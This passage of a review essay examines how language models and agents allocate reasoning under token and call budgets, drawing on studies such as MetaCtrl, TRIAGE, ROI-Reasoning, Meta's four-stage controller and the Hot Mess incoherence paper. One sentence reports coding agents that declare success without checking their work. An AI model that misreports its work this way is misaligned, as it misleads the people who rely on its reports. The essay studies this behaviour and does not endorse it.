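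The trainer still has to choose c, the penalty per token. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a hard question takes 20,000 tokens of work for a 15% chance of success. If the penalty for those tokens is 0.20, it exceeds the expected reward of 0.15, so the model learns to give up at once. This suits a user who values the answer as the trainer did, but one who values it ten times as much would want the model to try. Another approach is to state a target length in the prompt and penalise the model during training for missing it, so that the user can choose how long the model thinks. L1 (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) was an early use of reinforcement learning to control length this way.

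De Sabbata and colleagues took their reward from Russell and Wefald's value of a computation. For a question x with correct answer y, the reward for a piece of reasoning z is

R = log π(y given z and x) − log π(y given x) − γ log l(z)

Here π is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, l(z) is the number of tokens in the reasoning, and γ is 0.1. The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer, and the last is the cost. Suppose a model would give the correct answer with probability 0.5 if it didn't reason, and it has three pieces of reasoning to compare (using natural logarithms):

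| Tokens | Probability of the correct answer | Benefit | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.30 | −0.12 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The 100-token version scores higher. Under this reward, doubling the length always adds a penalty of 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07, so it raises the reward only if it multiplies the probability of the correct answer by more than about 1.07. Once that probability is above about 93%, no doubling can raise the reward. Because the penalty is logarithmic, going from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens adds the same penalty as going from 50 to 100, although a user would pay a hundred times more for the extra tokens. This mattered little in the experiment, where the reasoning averaged one or two hundred tokens, but current models can write tens of thousands.

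To train with this reward, De Sabbata and colleagues had the model write four pieces of reasoning for each question, kept the highest-scoring one that led to the right answer, and trained the model on the reasoning they kept. The questions covered science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. In the results below, "prompted" means the model saw worked examples but had no further training.

| Model | Prompted: accuracy (tokens) | Trained on correctness only: accuracy (tokens) | Trained with the length cost: accuracy (tokens) |
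|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 56.6% (194) | 63.2% (157) | 64.7% (123) |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.7% (148) | 63.9% (120) | 64.4% (96) |
| Mistral 7B | 57.5% (183) | 60.1% (157) | 60.5% (114) |

The length penalty reduced token use by 20–27% compared with training on correctness alone, at about the same accuracy. It also made the models more selective about when to write at length. Mistral wrote 125 tokens on hard questions, compared with 149 after training on correctness alone, and 32 on easy ones, compared with 98. On a test covering subjects outside the training data, models trained with the penalty used 29–55% fewer tokens, but Llama's accuracy was 54.5% instead of 56.3%, a difference within the margins of error. For Phi-2, the reduction was largest in subjects where reasoning helped least, such as American history, and smallest in mathematics.

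The method was tested on small models with short questions and had not been tried on agents. Unlike the learned rule of Callaway and colleagues, which estimates the value of each computation as it comes up, De Sabbata's models make no such estimate when they answer a question. The trainer could calculate the reward only because the correct answers were available. After training, the models rely on a learned habit to determine how long to think.

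### A second model that watches the reasoning

A question that is trivial for one model may be hard for another, and it can become easy halfway through, when the model finds the right approach. Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *MetaCtrl* that control should respond to the reasoning as it unfolds. They trained a small language model, the controller, to supervise a larger one, the reasoner, without retraining the reasoner. The reasoner pauses at the end of a paragraph, and the controller reads what it has written so far and either lets it continue or tells it to be more concise, to skip unnecessary steps, or to finish and answer.

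The controller learned by reinforcement learning. Each wrong answer scored −1, whatever its length. Each right answer scored

1 + 0.5 × (longest − own length) / (longest − shortest)

where "longest" and "shortest" refer to the correct attempts at the same question. If three correct attempts take 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, they score 1.5, 1.25 and 1. Stopping early on a wrong answer earns nothing, so the controller has no incentive to give up on hard questions. But the bonus measures only relative length. If the only two correct attempts take 1,000 and 1,010 tokens, they also score 1.5 and 1, so saving ten tokens can count as much as saving thousands.

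With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the reasoner, the controller raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 53.3% to 59.0% and cut token use by 47%. It also worked on reasoners it had not controlled during training. On the 32B version, it cut token use by 46%, while average accuracy fell only from 62.3% to 62.1%.

General-purpose models did worse as controllers. When GPT-5.6 Luna supervised the 7B reasoner, accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from 85.2% to 76.4%, because Luna often cut the reasoning short on difficult problems. Qwen-3.8-Flash more than doubled the length of the reasoning and lowered accuracy to 71.4%. Before training, MetaCtrl's own controller also stopped the reasoning too early. On the hardest problems, it let the reasoner continue less than 1% of the time, compared with 77% after training. It seems that a model can be good at solving problems but bad at judging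 when to stop.

Here a second model, the controller, ends the regress. The training reward counts only the reasoner's tokens and ignores the controller's own reading and choosing, just as the economists' model ignores the effort an agent spends choosing its effort. Wen and colleagues measured the total delay and found that the controller still saved a good deal of time. They also chose how much weight the reward gave to length. When they doubled that weight from 0.5 to 1, accuracy on the mathematics test fell to 82.0%, below the reasoner's accuracy without a controller.

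### How much of the thinking is wasted

Wen and colleagues define overthinking as continuing to reason after the expected benefit of more reasoning has fallen below its cost, and underthinking as stopping while the expected benefit still exceeds the cost. In their results, Qwen3-8B, another reasoning model, did both.

| Test | Without a thinking stage: accuracy (tokens) | Normal thinking: accuracy (tokens) | With MetaCtrl: accuracy (tokens) |
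|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 87.4% (1,480) | 92.2% (4,926) | 94.0% (2,294) |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% (7,121) | 63.3% (12,101) | 66.7% (8,645) |
| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 48.7% (5,219) | 59.9% (9,268) | 64.0% (4,134) |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 48.5% (2,564) | 52.5% (9,382) | 57.1% (3,518) |

On the science questions, normal thinking used almost four times as many tokens as skipping the thinking stage and scored only four points higher. On AIME, skipping that stage lowered the score by 40 points. A fixed rule such as "think less" would therefore help on the science questions but do great damage on AIME. On OlympiadBench, the controlled model used fewer tokens than the one without a thinking stage and got many more answers right, so results depend on what the model cuts as well as how much. Small differences on AIME mean little because it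 has only 30 questions.

Wasted tokens are one problem, and a correct answer that further thinking spoils is another. Du and colleagues studied this by giving a small model, Gemma 4 E4B, drafts to review. Each draft showed two counts and a percentage calculated from them, and the researchers could make the counts or the final answer wrong. There were 48 questions. With a general instruction to check the calculation, the results were:

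| Draft | Right after 64 tokens of review | Right after 320 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and answer both right | 48 | 45 |
| Counts right, answer wrong | 47 | 41 |
| Counts and answer both wrong | 5 | 24 |

The longer review repaired many of the worst drafts but spoiled some that were already right. If every draft is either wholly right or wholly wrong, the longer review raises accuracy only when more than about 14% of drafts are wrong, even without counting the extra tokens. That threshold is rough because it depends on just three spoiled answers, but it implies that a model needs an estimate of its own error rate to decide whether to check its work.

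A larger token budget doesn't fix every mistaken review. Du and colleagues also gave Qwen3-14B drafts with correct answers to questions it could solve from scratch. When told to extract the counts again from the source, the model finished within 40 tokens and lost 61 of the 63 correct answers. With a general review capped at 1,024 tokens, it lost only seven. The short review ended well below its token limit, so its failures came from how the model checked rather than from a lack of budget.

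### Right, wrong or unfinished

Accuracy figures can hide a further kind of failure. Jiang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to find the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. In one attempt, the model reached the right answer after 1,478 tokens. In another, it got a remainder wrong, rejected 97 and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. In a third, it was still testing small primes when it hit the 4,096-token cap.

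Competing risks, a method borrowed from medical statistics, gives the probability that a model's response is right, wrong or unfinished at every budget. Medical researchers use it when patients may die of one of several causes and some are still alive when the study ends. For language models, right and wrong answers correspond to two causes of death, and attempts cut off at the maximum budget correspond to patients still alive at the end.

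Suppose that by 4,000 tokens 60% of attempts have finished correctly, 10% have finished incorrectly and 30% are unfinished, and that by 8,000 tokens the figures are 70%, 20% and 10%. The chance of getting a right answer has risen from 60% to 70%, but accuracy among the finished attempts has fallen from 86% to 78%. It has fallen because the attempts that finish late are on harder questions or have gone badly, so the fall is not evidence of overthinking.

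Such a curve can also be used to decide when to stop. GPT-6 Astra's output costs $50 per million tokens, so 1,000 tokens cost 5 cents. If a right answer is worth $1 and a wrong one nothing, another 1,000 tokens are worth buying if they bring at least a 5% chance of finishing correctly. The calculation should also include the later part of the curve, because judging one stretch at a time would repeat the mistake of the one-step rule. But CRATER predicts the curve from the question before the model starts, so it can't account for how a particular attempt is going.

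*Answer Delivery Under a Shared Token Budget* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can waste its token budget, which need different remedies. The model may keep reasoning after it has an answer, in which case it should be stopped. Or it may use up the budget without stating an answer, in which case it should be prompted to answer while it still has tokens left. Prompting reduces the number of missing answers but doesn't make the answers correct. Some of MetaCtrl's gain in accuracy may come from this kind of prompting, because its instruction to finish could produce answers in attempts that would otherwise have run out of tokens.

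Models differ in how well they perform under a tight token limit. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six models with limits of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, instead of their usual maximum of up to 256,000. How well a model performed under these limits depended more on how few tokens it normally used than on how accurate it was without a limit. When a response is cut off, Anthropic suggests raising the limit if the answer needed the reasoning and lowering the effort if the model was overthinking. The user can't easily tell which happened, though, because a truncated response looks much the same in both cases.

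Some systems generate several answers and have a judge, often another language model, choose between them or check them. The judge can run out of tokens too. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) found that a judge may use its whole budget thinking and give no verdict, so a solution can lose its majority even though no judge rejected it. *BOSS* (2026) counts all tokens for generating and judging, including prompts, against a single budget. Before each call, it checks that the most the call could use still fits in what is left. If 3,000 tokens remain, a judge with a 1,200-token prompt and a 500-token output cap can run, but a new attempt with a 400-token prompt and a 3,000-token output cap can't. This guarantees that the system stays within its budget, but it doesn't determine whether the next tokens should go to another attempt or to better judging of existing attempts.

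## How well models divide thinking across tasks and long projects

When several tasks share one budget, the opportunity cost of thinking about one of them can be much larger than the cost in tokens and delay. Suppose the coding agent has 20 minutes for two patches. Thinking about the first for T minutes is worth 100(1 − e^(−T/10)) dollars, as before, and the same time on the second is worth three times as much. The best split is 4.5 minutes for the first patch and 15.5 for the second, which is worth $273. At that split, another minute on either patch would add $6.37, so a minute spent on one costs $6.37 of value on the other, over three times the $2 it costs in tokens and lost sales.

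An agent that ignores this can do badly even if it handles each patch sensibly. If it takes the patches in order and stops thinking about each when another minute is worth less than $2, it spends 16.1 minutes on the first. That leaves only 3.9 minutes for the more valuable patch, and the total falls to $177. Giving each patch ten minutes is worth $253.

For some tasks, such as exam questions, a model gets no credit until it finishes. Dividing a token budget among such tasks resembles the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. Suppose a model has 8,000 tokens and three questions. The first is worth 5 points and takes 6,000 tokens, the second is worth 5 and takes 3,000, and the third is worth 10 and takes 5,000. If the model works in order, it finishes only the first question and scores 5. If it skips that question, it can finish the other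 two and score 15.

A good rule of thumb is to start with the questions worth the most points per token. But how many tokens a question will take is unclear until the model has tried it, so the model has to estimate, and estimating may use tokens from the same budget.

### Exams with one token budget

In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave language models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems. Each model saw all the questions and their point values at once, and had a single budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam. It could work in any order, skip questions or return to them later. The researchers used the question labels in the model's reasoning to work out how many tokens it used on each question, and when.

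The table shows the average correlations for seven models. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly, −1 that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 that they are unrelated.

| Relationship | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens spent and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Order of work and position in the exam | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
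| Tokens spent and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Tokens spent and point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the exam in the order they saw it and spent less effort on later questions, especially in long exams. Working in order is defensible if a model can't tell from the text which questions are hard. Ignoring the point values is harder to defend, because they were printed next to the questions and took almost no effort to use.

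Models used more tokens on harder questions, but less reliably as the exams got longer. Fan and colleagues interpret this as a reaction rather than a plan. They suggest that a model that has started a hard question keeps going while it has enough tokens left. In one set of ten-question exams, 32% of all reasoning tokens went to questions that the same model had failed when it had up to 40,960 tokens for that question alone. The models were no better than random selection at choosing the questions with the most points per token.

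How much a model loses by working through an exam in order depends on how the questions are arranged. DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower when the hardest questions came first and were worth the fewest points than when the same questions ran from easy to hard. Most of the smaller models lost little or nothing. One of them, Qwen3-32B, tended to work on later questions first in the hard-first exams.

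Fan and colleagues also tried telling the models that questions differ in difficulty and that they should plan their token use wisely. On 20-question exams, this raised the share of questions that five open-weight models seriously attempted from 40% to 54%. But the correlation between the tokens used on a question and its point value fell from 0.16 to 0.08, so the models spread their effort over more questions without directing it to the more valuable ones. A hint that they could skip questions raised the share by less, and a hint to recheck answers did not raise it.

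For comparison, the researchers also had each model solve every question separately with an equal share of the budget, which required no decisions about priorities. On five-question exams, the models did 2.6 percentage points better on average when they divided the budget themselves. On ten-question exams, the two methods were nearly equal. On 20-question exams, where priorities mattered most, all seven models did worse when they divided the budget themselves, by 5 points on average. Part of that difference may come from the distraction of seeing 20 questions at once.

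The other models in the study were Qwen3 8B and 14B and two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so the results don't establish how Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would divide their thinking across an exam. But the results give some reason to doubt that being good at solving problems is enough to divide thinking well, because DeepSeek-V4 Flash seriously attempted only 23% of the questions in the longest exams, the lowest share of any model.

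### Planning before any work begins

In an exam, a model plans and solves problems in one stretch of reasoning. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested planning separately on 20 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini families.

1. Each model attempted every problem once. The researchers recorded whether its answer was right and how many tokens it used.
2. The model then saw about 30 of the problems together, with a budget equal to half the tokens it had used on them.
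3. It wrote a plan that listed which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to allow for each.
4. The researchers scored the plan against the recorded attempts, so the model never carried it out.

Every problem was worth one point. The measure of success was

efficiency = (plan's score − random order's score) / (best possible score − random order's score)

Suppose a random order scores 8 and a planner with perfect knowledge scores 18. An efficiency of 0.10 then means a score of 9, and an efficiency of −0.60 means a score of 2.

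When scoring treated the token allowances as advisory, so that each problem used as many tokens as it had before, the plans' average efficiency was 0.10, slightly better than a random order. When scoring treated the allowances as binding, the average was −0.60. A problem with too small an allowance used it up and earned nothing, while one with too large an allowance left fewer tokens for the others.

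The binding rule is severe because it scores a model as if it would need as many tokens as before, though with a small allowance it might have found a shorter solution. The random order used for comparison also had no binding allowances. The figure of −0.60 therefore reflects both poor planning and a harder test.

A second analysis avoids most of this difficulty. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta kept each model's choice and order of problems but replaced its allowances with equal shares of the same budget. This recovered 57% of the efficiency lost when the models' own allowances were enforced. Allowing each problem its recorded usage plus 20% recovered 89%. As in the long exams, equal shares did better than the allowances the models set.

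The models' main weakness seems to be estimating how many tokens a solution will take, rather than recognising which problems they can solve. When ten model configurations were given only problems they had already solved, efficiency with binding allowances was still negative in 66 of 71 sets. This fits the earlier finding that coding agents underestimate their own token use.

More reasoning helped the models solve problems but did not consistently improve their plans. It did help them recognise questions that had no answer. Ten models were tested both with and without extended reasoning, and they left 47% of these questions out of their plans with it, compared with 26% without it. Neither result accounts for the tokens a model used to write its plan, because those tokens did not count against the budget.

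### Training a model to skip problems

Prompting for a plan did little for the models in the exam study, but training may do more. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to predict the length of each solution before writing it. The model first labels each problem as needing under 256 tokens, 256 to 512 tokens, or more than 512 tokens, or as one it should skip.

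The model learned to label problems by how many tokens it would use, from examples that included problems it had repeatedly failed and should therefore skip. It then trained with reinforcement learning on three-problem tests, with a limit of 1,024 tokens per test. It earned a point for a problem only if its answer was right and its label matched the number of tokens it used. The labels matched actual use in 87–92% of cases, though a model can also make its prediction come true by adjusting how much it writes.

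The hardest test put difficult problems first, so a model that worked through them in full would run out of tokens before it reached the easy ones. The table gives the average score out of 3.

| Method | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, no extra training | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Small model, told to plan before solving | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Small model, trained on correct answers only | 1.19 | 0.68 |
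| Small model, trained with cost labels | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.27 | 0.32 |

Asking the untrained model to plan lowered its performance because the plan used tokens it needed for answers. Training helped a great deal, but much of the benefit did not require the model to predict costs. At the training budget of 1,024 tokens, the model did slightly better when it learned only from correct answers, without cost labels. The cost labels helped when the budget was cut to 512 tokens and the model had to give up more.

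Some of the improvement is also unrelated to dividing a budget. Even with 4,096 tokens, which is generous for three short solutions, the trained model scored 38% on these papers, compared with 21% for the untrained one. But cutting the budget to 512 tokens lowered the untrained model's score by about three-quarters and the trained model's by less than a fifth. Training therefore seems to have improved both the solutions and the model's use of a tight budget.

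Zhao and colleagues required the model to answer problems in a fixed order, and it could not return to one it had skipped. A person taking an exam can spend a minute on a hard question, judge their progress and come back to it later. The training also treated problems as independent, but the parts of a long software project depend on one another.

### Paying for a controller

Long projects raise a further question, because an agent that makes hundreds of calls to a language model can use some of them to decide what the others should do. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, researchers at Meta tested whether this is worth the calls it uses. Their agent has workers, which do the task, and a controller, which decides what the workers should do next. The controller repeats a cycle of four stages:

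1. **Assess.** It reads the workers' new results and updates a short summary of the project.
2. **Propose.** It lists things the workers could do next. It doesn't see the remaining budget at this stage, so that it won't rule out expensive ideas too early.
3. **Evaluate.** It weighs the proposals against the remaining budget and picks one.
4. **Dispatch.** It writes instructions for the workers and chooses which earlier results each should see, or it stops and submits an answer.

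Each stage may take several calls. The calls made by the controller and the workers come out of the same budget, so that

calls left after a cycle = calls left before − controller's calls − workers' calls

The experiment therefore directly tests metareasoning, which has to improve the work enough to make up for the calls it uses. Anyone who adds a controller must decide how much computation to reserve for it, a problem Horvitz and Breese described. Here the controller decides this as it runs, using a language model's judgment rather than a calculated value of computation.

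The researchers compared this agent with one that had the same workers and budget but simpler control. The simpler agent chose each action in a single call, after reading the whole history of the run. On ProgramBench, a test in which agents rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they can run but not read, the results with a budget of 1,200 calls were:

| Model | Simple control | Four-stage control |
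|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.7% | 71.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 67.2% |

The percentages are the average share of hidden tests that the rebuilt programs passed. Four-stage control also scored about 4 points higher on average across three sets of reasoning problems with a budget of 100 calls.

The four-stage controller could lower scores when fewer calls were available. At 400 calls, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% with four-stage control and 62.7% with simple control, and GPT-5.5 also did slightly worse with the controller. This was probably because the controller used calls that the workers needed, and the project ended before better decisions could make up for the loss.

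Some of GPT-5.5's 7.8-point gain with four-stage control may come from continuing to work rather than from choosing the work well. With simple control, it stopped after using about 18% of its 1,200 calls, while the agents with four-stage control used about five times as many, roughly 89% to 101% of the limit. They could slightly exceed the limit because workers finished assignments they had started.

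Persistence can't be the whole explanation for every model, though. As the budget for Opus 4.8 rose from 400 to 1,200 calls, the agent with simple control went from using 376 calls to 768, but its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%. The agent with four-stage control gained more than ten points over the same range.

The experiment cannot show which difference between the two agents caused the improvement, because they differ in three ways: the four stages, the short summary that replaces the full history, and the controller's access to stored results. On some mathematical proofs, the simple agent's history grew to more than a million characters, and language models often have trouble finding information in very long texts. The short summary might therefore have produced much of the improvement without the four-stage cycle. Finding out would require removing one component at a time.

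The budget also counts calls, which vary in length and price, so the results do not show which method gave better value for money. If the shop's owner paid by the token, she could not tell from these figures whether the controller was worth having.

There is some evidence that the controller helped by judging finished proofs more accurately than the workers judged their own. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the controller's verdicts ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 88% of the time. The workers' confidence did so 55% of the time, which is little better than chance. The gap was smaller for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. An agent that can recognise a good result has a better basis for deciding whether to continue.

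Extra assessment did not always help. On chess problems, the agent with four-stage control did worse than the simple one. In the runs the researchers sampled, further checking sometimes led it to abandon a correct answer. Long reviews had the same effect on the small models that Du and colleagues tested.

### Stopping at the first attempt

GPT-5.5 under simple control left most of its budget unused, even though more work could have improved its programs. Stronger models may have a similar weakness on work with no automatic test of success. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts.

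The tasks come from a collection that *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes as work the group does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch's staff don't normally submit a first draft of a research plan, so an agent that does so is probably underthinking. It may stop because it estimates that more work isn't worthwhile, or because it fails to detect faults in its draft. In the second case, a larger budget would help little unless something else prompted the agent to check for faults.

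### Thinking instead of looking

An agent can also use its budget on the wrong kind of activity. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied coding agents that reasoned about what would happen instead of running the code to find out. They use "overthinking" to mean this preference, not reasoning for longer than is worthwhile. They describe three forms of it: some agents make plan after plan and never act, some issue a string of commands without waiting to see whether the first one worked, and some give up or declare success without checking.

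A language model read about 4,000 records of agents working on real software problems and scored each from 0 to 10 for this behaviour. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2. Models with higher scores solved fewer problems, but this doesn't prove that the behaviour caused the failures, because smaller models tended to have higher scores and would probably solve fewer problems anyway.

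OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, showed slightly less of this behaviour when it reasoned more, averaging 2.77 at low effort and 2.43 at high effort. The amount of reasoning was therefore not the problem in itself. Having o1 issue commands through a built-in tool-calling format made a much larger difference. Its score fell to 1.05, and the share of problems it solved rose from 29% to 48%. Some of what looks like bad judgment about when to stop thinking may therefore come from an awkward way of issuing commands.

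Cuadron and colleagues also used the scores to choose between attempts. One run of o1 at high effort cost $1,400 and solved 29.1% of the test problems, while one at low effort cost $400 and solved 21.0%. Running it twice at low effort and keeping the attempt with the lower score solved 27.3% for $800. That price excludes the model that read and scored the attempts, so here too the saving is smaller than it looks.

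These agents are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The distinction still matters when an agent has to divide a budget. If a targeted test takes less than a second, the coding agent should usually run it rather than reason for a minute about whether it would pass.

### When to start thinking

A thinking budget is harder to divide if the tasks are not all known at the start. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (Zhang, 2026) discusses systems that receive information gradually, such as voice assistants. A system that starts thinking early has more time to finish than one that waits for better information, but it may be working on the wrong thing.

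Zhang gives an example with made-up timings. A computer reads a sports report that arrives in four parts over four seconds. At 4.5 seconds, it must answer a question about the score. If it knows the question from the beginning, it can count the relevant points as they arrive. If the question comes only at the end, it can wait and then count, build an index that covers every possible question, or guess the question and start counting early.

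| Strategy | Answer ready (seconds) | Computing time used (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Question known from the start | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| Wait for the question | 5.25 | 1.25 |
| Build a general index | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Guess the question correctly | 4.50 | 1.75 |
| Guess the question wrongly | 5.50 | 2.75 |

With a budget of 3.5 seconds of computing time, the index is the best choice for a late question because it always meets the deadline. With only 2.75 seconds, the index no longer fits the budget, and guessing is the best of these strategies. If the guess is right 60% of the time, the chance of answering on time is also 60%. Waiting uses the least computing time but always misses the deadline.

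The coding agent faces a similar choice while a customer is still describing a fault. It could read the payment code in general, guess which function is to blame, or work on another patch until the description is complete. If it starts early and the customer then adds that the fault appears only on phones, the agent must spend time checking which of its conclusions still hold. Zhang argues that a system should count the effort it expects to spend on such repairs when it decides whether to start. The paper proposes experiments but reports none, so it does not show how well current models make this choice.

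### How many levels of control pay

The same controller can help a long project and harm a short one. Suppose a controller takes 5 minutes and makes the remaining work 25% more productive. An agent with T minutes in total then gets as much done as it would in 1.25(T − 5) minutes without the controller, which is more than T only if T is above 25. The result is equivalent to 6.25 minutes of work when T is 10, and 68.75 minutes when T is 60.

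A second controller, in charge of the first, has less room to save time. If it only makes the first one faster, it can save at most the 5 minutes the first one takes, however long the project lasts. If it halves that time, it must take less than 2.5 minutes itself to be worth having. It could help more by improving the first controller's decisions, but it would need information about the project that the first controller lacks.

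The Meta experiment supports using one explicit level of control on long runs and leaving it out of short ones. The run length at which control becomes worthwhile will vary with the model and the task. For Opus 4.8 on ProgramBench, it was between 400 and 1,200 calls. On shorter work, dividing thinking equally or relying on a trained habit may be better than asking a model to plan, because both use few or no tokens at run time.

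None of these experiments put a second controller above the first. The researchers made the higher-level choices beforehand, such as the four stages or the cost labels. Meta's agent can decide to check a proof again, but it cannot cut its four stages to two when only 400 calls are available. A designer could get much of the benefit of cutting stages from a fixed rule that turns the controller off for small budgets, and applying the rule would take no calls.

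## Whether choosing when to stop makes an agent unpredictable

Whatever ends an agent's deliberation, whether a habit, a timer or a designer's rule, the agent might have acted differently after another minute of thought. This suggests that limited agents are unpredictable, but the word has at least three meanings:

- The agent acts differently in identical runs. For example, two copies of the coding agent get the same patch and the same instructions, and one deploys it while the other revises it.
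- Its acts shift sharply with small changes in cost or budget. It might deploy if a minute of thinking costs $2.05 but think longer and revise if a minute costs $2.00.
- An observer who knows its goals cannot tell what it will do.

An agent can be unpredictable without choosing when to stop thinking. A program that flips a coin varies between runs, but the price of computing doesn't affect what it does. A chess program that always searches six moves ahead may play the same move every time in a given position, yet someone who knows only that its goal is to win may be unable to guess the move.

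### The argument from stopping points

The regress seems to make agents unpredictable in the sense that concerns the observer:

1. What an agent does depends on where its deliberation stops.
2. Its goals do not fix where its deliberation stops.
3. So its goals do not fix what it does, and an observer who knows only the goals cannot predict it.

The regress is the reason to believe the second premise. Something other than a calculation has to end the regress, and whatever ends it can differ between two agents who want the same thing.

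In the share-price problem, an agent buys samples before predicting whether a price will rise or fall, and its prediction can depend on when it stops. Suppose two agents have the same goal and initial beliefs, but one pays 0.045 per sample and the other pays 0.055. Each follows the best policy for its sampling cost. The samples, in order, point up, down and down. The agent paying 0.055 stops after the first sample and predicts a rise. The agent paying 0.045 buys a second sample, which produces a tie, then a third, and predicts a fall.

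The two plans lead to different acts in only one case in six, because the second sample must conflict with the first and the third must match the second. When each sample reduces the agent's payoff by 0.045, the extra samples add only about 0.007 net on average, and at 0.05 the two plans are equally good. A small change in this deduction can therefore reverse the act while hardly affecting how well the agent does, though the reversal may matter a great deal to anyone relying on the prediction.

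The first premise is often false. In the intensive-care example, once both limits on the probability of respiratory failure were above 0.2, every later stopping point led to the same treatment. The second premise is true of the share-price agents only if their goals exclude the cost of a sample. Anyone who knows that cost can work out when each agent will stop.

The main objection is that a known and fixed stopping rule makes behaviour predictable again. In Hay and colleagues' model, an agent that follows a given policy always does the same thing after the same results. They also prove that if the agent has an alternative of known value, the values for which it should keep computing form one unbroken range. An observer then needs at most two numbers, the ends of that range, to know whether the agent will stop in a given state.

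An observer who hasn't seen the samples may be unable to predict the agent's choice, just as someone who hasn't seen the weather forecast can't tell whether a perfectly rational walker will carry an umbrella. What an agent does always depends on its beliefs as well as its goals, so the argument's conclusion holds for every agent, limited or not. Limited thinking only adds the stopping rule to what an observer has to know.

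That can still be a serious practical problem. Nobody can read a language model's stopping rule from its weights, and even when the rule is known, working out what the agent will do may take as much computation as the agent used. To predict such an agent, people mostly have to run it many times and see what it does.

### How *The Hot Mess of AI* measures inconsistent failure

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by making the same mistake every time or by doing different things on different attempts. They gave models each task at least 30 times and split the average error into two parts:

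error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how widely its attempts scatter around that average. Their main measure is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

incoherence = variance / error

A value of 0 means the model repeats the same mistake, and a value of 1 means its errors come entirely from variation between attempts. For coding tasks, the error is the share of tests the program fails. If a task has only one test, the calculation is as follows.

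| Attempts that pass, out of 30 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

With one test, incoherence equals the pass rate. A model that passes 24 of 30 attempts is therefore four times as "incoherent" as one that passes 6, although their results vary equally. Over many tests, incoherence is roughly the chance that the model would pass a test on a new attempt after just failing it.

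The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 or earlier. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and answered questions about safety, such as whether they would accept being switched off. The worked examples in the prompt changed between attempts at the science and general-knowledge questions, so not all the variation in those answers came from repeating the same prompt.

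Incoherence rose with the length of reasoning or, in the coding tasks, with the number of actions. Questions that take longer are usually harder, so Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was considerably more incoherent but about as accurate.

The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance. Because the models chose every step deterministically, this variance was between different starting points rather than repeated attempts.

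Raising the reasoning effort improved accuracy on the science questions and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers worked better, because it reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers. An agent can't average actions that it can't undo, such as deleting the shop's payment records.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, its failures are likely to be inconsistent rather than directed at a stable goal.

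### What the critics dispute

RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objected to the definition in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. Because incoherence is a ratio, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as extremely incoherent, though it almost never goes wrong. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent can't pursue a goal effectively, and RobertM accused Hägele and colleagues of switching between the two meanings.

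He also disputed the claims about size, arguing that in most of the experiments incoherence fell or stayed the same as models grew. For the Gemma 3 models, it fell on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

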